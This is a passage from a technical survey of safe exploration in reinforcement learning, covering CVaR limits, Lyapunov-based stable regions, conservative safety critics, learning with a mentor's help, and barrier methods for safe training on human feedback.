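E[max(C − z, 0)] ≤ α(d − z).

The left-hand side is a mean, so DOPE can enforce the condition if the state includes the remaining budget and the constraint sums the amount each step adds to the overrun. Every policy run during learning then meets the CVaR limit, with the same probability as before.

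A tail guarantee needs far more data or far more prior knowledge. With z = 10, the baseline never overruns its budget, and the slack is 0.05 × (20 − 10) = 0.5 instead of 10, which multiplies the bound on baseline-only episodes by 400. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the budget can take 11 values, which adds another factor of 121 because the bound grows with the square of the number of states. These are upper bounds, so the actual increase may be smaller.

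Lee and colleagues limit CVaR without such a guarantee. In their tests with speed limits, they check whether the learned threshold matches the CVaR of the violations after training.

### Widening a region known to be stable

For a physical machine, the outside knowledge can be that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) uses this assumption to extend a small safe region step by step. It defines failure as leaving the region of attraction, the set of states from which the current policy always brings the machine back to its goal.

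To prove that a region has this property, they use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a pendulum measured from its resting position. If v falls at every step from every state where it is at most c, a run that starts in this region never leaves it and eventually reaches the goal. They therefore only have to check a single step from each state in the region.

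The learner doesn't know exactly where a step will lead. It starts from a rough physical model and estimates the model's errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every state and action. It then checks each state on a grid. A state passes if the highest plausible value of v after the step is below the current value by more than a correction for the gaps between grid points. Suppose v is now 10, the predicted next value is 8 with a margin of 1.5, and the correction is 0.4. The highest plausible value is 9.5, which is below 9.6 (10 minus 0.4), so the state passes. With a margin of 2, the highest plausible value would be 10, so the state would fail and the learner would have to collect more data nearby.

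This test covers the worst case among the model's plausible errors. Within the states and actions that pass, the learner can minimise its ordinary mean cost. It collects data where it is most uncertain, but only with actions that keep the machine inside the region. As the margins of error shrink, more states pass and the region grows.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated region lies inside the true region and no measurement drives the machine out of the true region. This probability covers all rounds of learning jointly. The guarantee applies to every run, including rare ones, whereas a limit on mean cost constrains only the average.

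The assumptions are correspondingly strong. The learner needs a policy that is stable in some small region, a suitable Lyapunov function, and limits on how abruptly the dynamics can change. The machine must also be deterministic, with noise only in the measurements, so the proof does not cover a large random gust of wind.

In the experiment, a neural network learned to balance a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region was much larger, the controller performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theorem's margins of error too conservative and used narrower ones. These narrower margins hold with high probability for each state separately, not for all states at once.

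The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables. A pendulum has two, angle and speed, so 100 cells per variable make 10,000 grid points. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables and would need 10²⁸ points. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest refining the grid only where necessary.

### Filters and backup policies

Berkenkamp and colleagues' method can use any exploration strategy, provided the current policy takes over at the edge of the safe region. A policy that does this is called a backup policy. Some earlier methods assumed a backup policy that works from every state, but Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that it's unclear how to find one.

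A safety filter applies the same idea to individual actions. It checks each action the learner proposes and replaces any that fail the check. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a filter without a safe policy or a model. The agent receives only a signal of whether it has just failed, from which a neural network called the safety critic learns the probability that an action will lead to failure.

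Training makes the critic deliberately pessimistic. It raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data, so unfamiliar actions look more dangerous. Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy, looking for one whose estimated failure probability is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate),

where χ is the permitted failure probability per episode. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, ε is 0.0002. If the recent rate rises above 0.03, ε becomes negative and no probability can pass. The agent then takes the action with the lowest estimate, however high that is, because it has no backup policy.

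Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy's failure probability is at most χ plus some error terms, minus a term for the critic's pessimism. One of the error terms is

√(2κ) · γε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where κ limits how much the policy can change in one update and ε_C is the largest average effect of the new policy's actions on the failure probability in any state. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, this is 1,400 times ε_C. The bound is therefore informative only if ε_C is tiny or the critic is very pessimistic.

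In five simulated robot tasks, the method led to up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. The agent still failed during training, even when χ was zero. Average failures fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that zero failures is impossible in their setting, because the agent has to fail a few times to learn what failure is.

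If the designer has a backup policy and a trustworthy model, the filter can test each proposed action with any of the objectives from earlier sections. The test evaluates taking the action once and following the backup from then on. Suppose this leads to a crash with probability at most 0.001, a crash costs 100, and nothing else has a cost. With a limit of 1, the action passes a test on the mean, which is at most 0.1. It fails a test on CVaR at α = 0.05, which can be as high as 2, and a worst-case test, where the score is 100. All three tests need the upper bound of 0.001, which has to come from the model.

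A long run can be unsafe even if each action passes its own test. The CVaR test above accepts a crash probability of up to 0.0005 per action. If 1,000 actions each carry this risk, the chance of at least one crash is 39 per cent. To keep the static CVaR of the whole run below 1, the total crash probability must be at most 0.0005, an average of one in two million per action. A filter for long runs therefore has to track a risk budget across the run, as a planner for static CVaR does.

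### Asking a mentor

A designer can supply, instead of a model, a person who knows what to do. For example, a human driver in an autonomous vehicle can take over in unfamiliar situations. The agent should need less help as it learns, or it would only be assisting the human.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats each situation as a point in a space of features and lets the agent ask a mentor what to do there. The agent never observes how risky its own actions are. Its score is the probability of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe, and its regret is the mentor's score minus its own. The main assumption is that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

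Even this is not enough in general. The paper proves that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would.

The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks only 100 questions. It has to guess in nearly all sections and gets about half of them wrong. Each mistake adds a risk of catastrophe of about one in 40,000 on average, so asking a question to prevent a single mistake hardly seems worthwhile. But half a million mistakes leave the agent with less than a one in 100,000 chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

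A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in the class and lowers the weights of those whose actions differ from the mentor's. At each step it samples a policy according to these weights and takes that policy's action, but it queries the mentor instead if the situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended that action. The weighting makes mistakes rare, and querying the mentor in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. Both the regret and the fraction of steps with a query go to zero over time.

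They do so slowly if situations have many features. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of questions in T steps grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features, and the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Over a million steps, this gives 100,000 questions and a regret of 0.01 with one feature, but about 720,000 questions and a regret of 0.52 with ten.

The later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world without resets. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often. The proof compares the agent only with the mentor, so the agent inherits any dangerous habits the mentor has.

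The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* also has a mentor, but it plans for the worst of the worlds it finds plausible. By making the agent pessimistic enough, the designer can raise the probability that it never causes an unprecedented event as high as desired, for events up to a chosen level of complexity. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad, because it avoids unprecedented good ones too. It still earns at least as much as the mentor.

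Here a worst-case objective does contribute to safety during learning, because the mentor's behaviour provides safe examples and the agent's pessimism makes it less likely to depart from them. However, the agent is idealised, and the paper gives a practical algorithm only for very simple sets of possible worlds.

### Safe training on human feedback

When developers fine-tune a language model on human feedback, they may show people answers from every intermediate policy as well as the final one. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) therefore requires every policy that produces answers during training to meet a limit on average harmlessness. This includes the slightly altered policies that the method uses to find out which changes would help.

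Their method starts from a policy known to meet all the limits with some margin, such as a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. It then maximises

average helpfulness + η · Σ log(margin),

where the sum runs over the limits and η is a small positive number. The logarithm acts as a barrier. Its contribution to the gradient is η divided by the margin, times the direction that increases the margin. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01, so the push away from the limit gets stronger as the policy approaches it.

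Human evaluators judge only which of two answers is better and whether a single answer is acceptable. The method uses these judgements to estimate each margin, then subtracts the possible error. If the estimate is 0.05 and the error may be 0.03, it uses 0.02. It also limits the size of each update so that no margin can shrink by more than half. It generates both answers with the same random seed to reduce noise when comparing two policies.

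With high probability, every policy in the training run stays within the limits. The proof assumes that a policy near any limit can be changed in a way that moves it away from all nearby limits at once. It also requires a known relation between the true quality of an answer and the probability of a favourable judgement.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with one that uses multipliers, which rise only after a violation. They tested both methods on a decision problem with six states and three limits, then on a language model with 3 billion parameters. A negative margin means a policy broke a limit.

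| Test | Multipliers: policies over a limit | Multipliers: worst margin | Barrier: policies over a limit | Barrier: worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small problem, less noise | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0 | 0.052 |
| Small problem, more noise | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Language model | 43.5% | −0.51 | 0 | 0.025 |

The barrier method raised the language model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the multiplier method raised it to 2.94. The multiplier method's policies that met the limit still averaged 2.86, so safe training did lead to a smaller gain in helpfulness.

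Training also required a lot of feedback. The researchers trained only eight parameters, in a small adapter attached to the model, but at the batch sizes they report, 300 updates require about 157 million human judgements, which they simulated with other models. In theory, the number of judgements needed to get within ε of the best safe policy is of the order of ε⁻⁸ + p⁵ε⁻⁷, where p is the number of trained parameters. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the first term doesn't depend on p, but even with eight parameters, the second term is larger unless ε is below about 0.00003. An ordinary adapter has millions of parameters, which makes p⁵ at least 10³⁰.

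The limit applies to average harmlessness, so, like any limit on a mean, it can miss rare but very bad answers.
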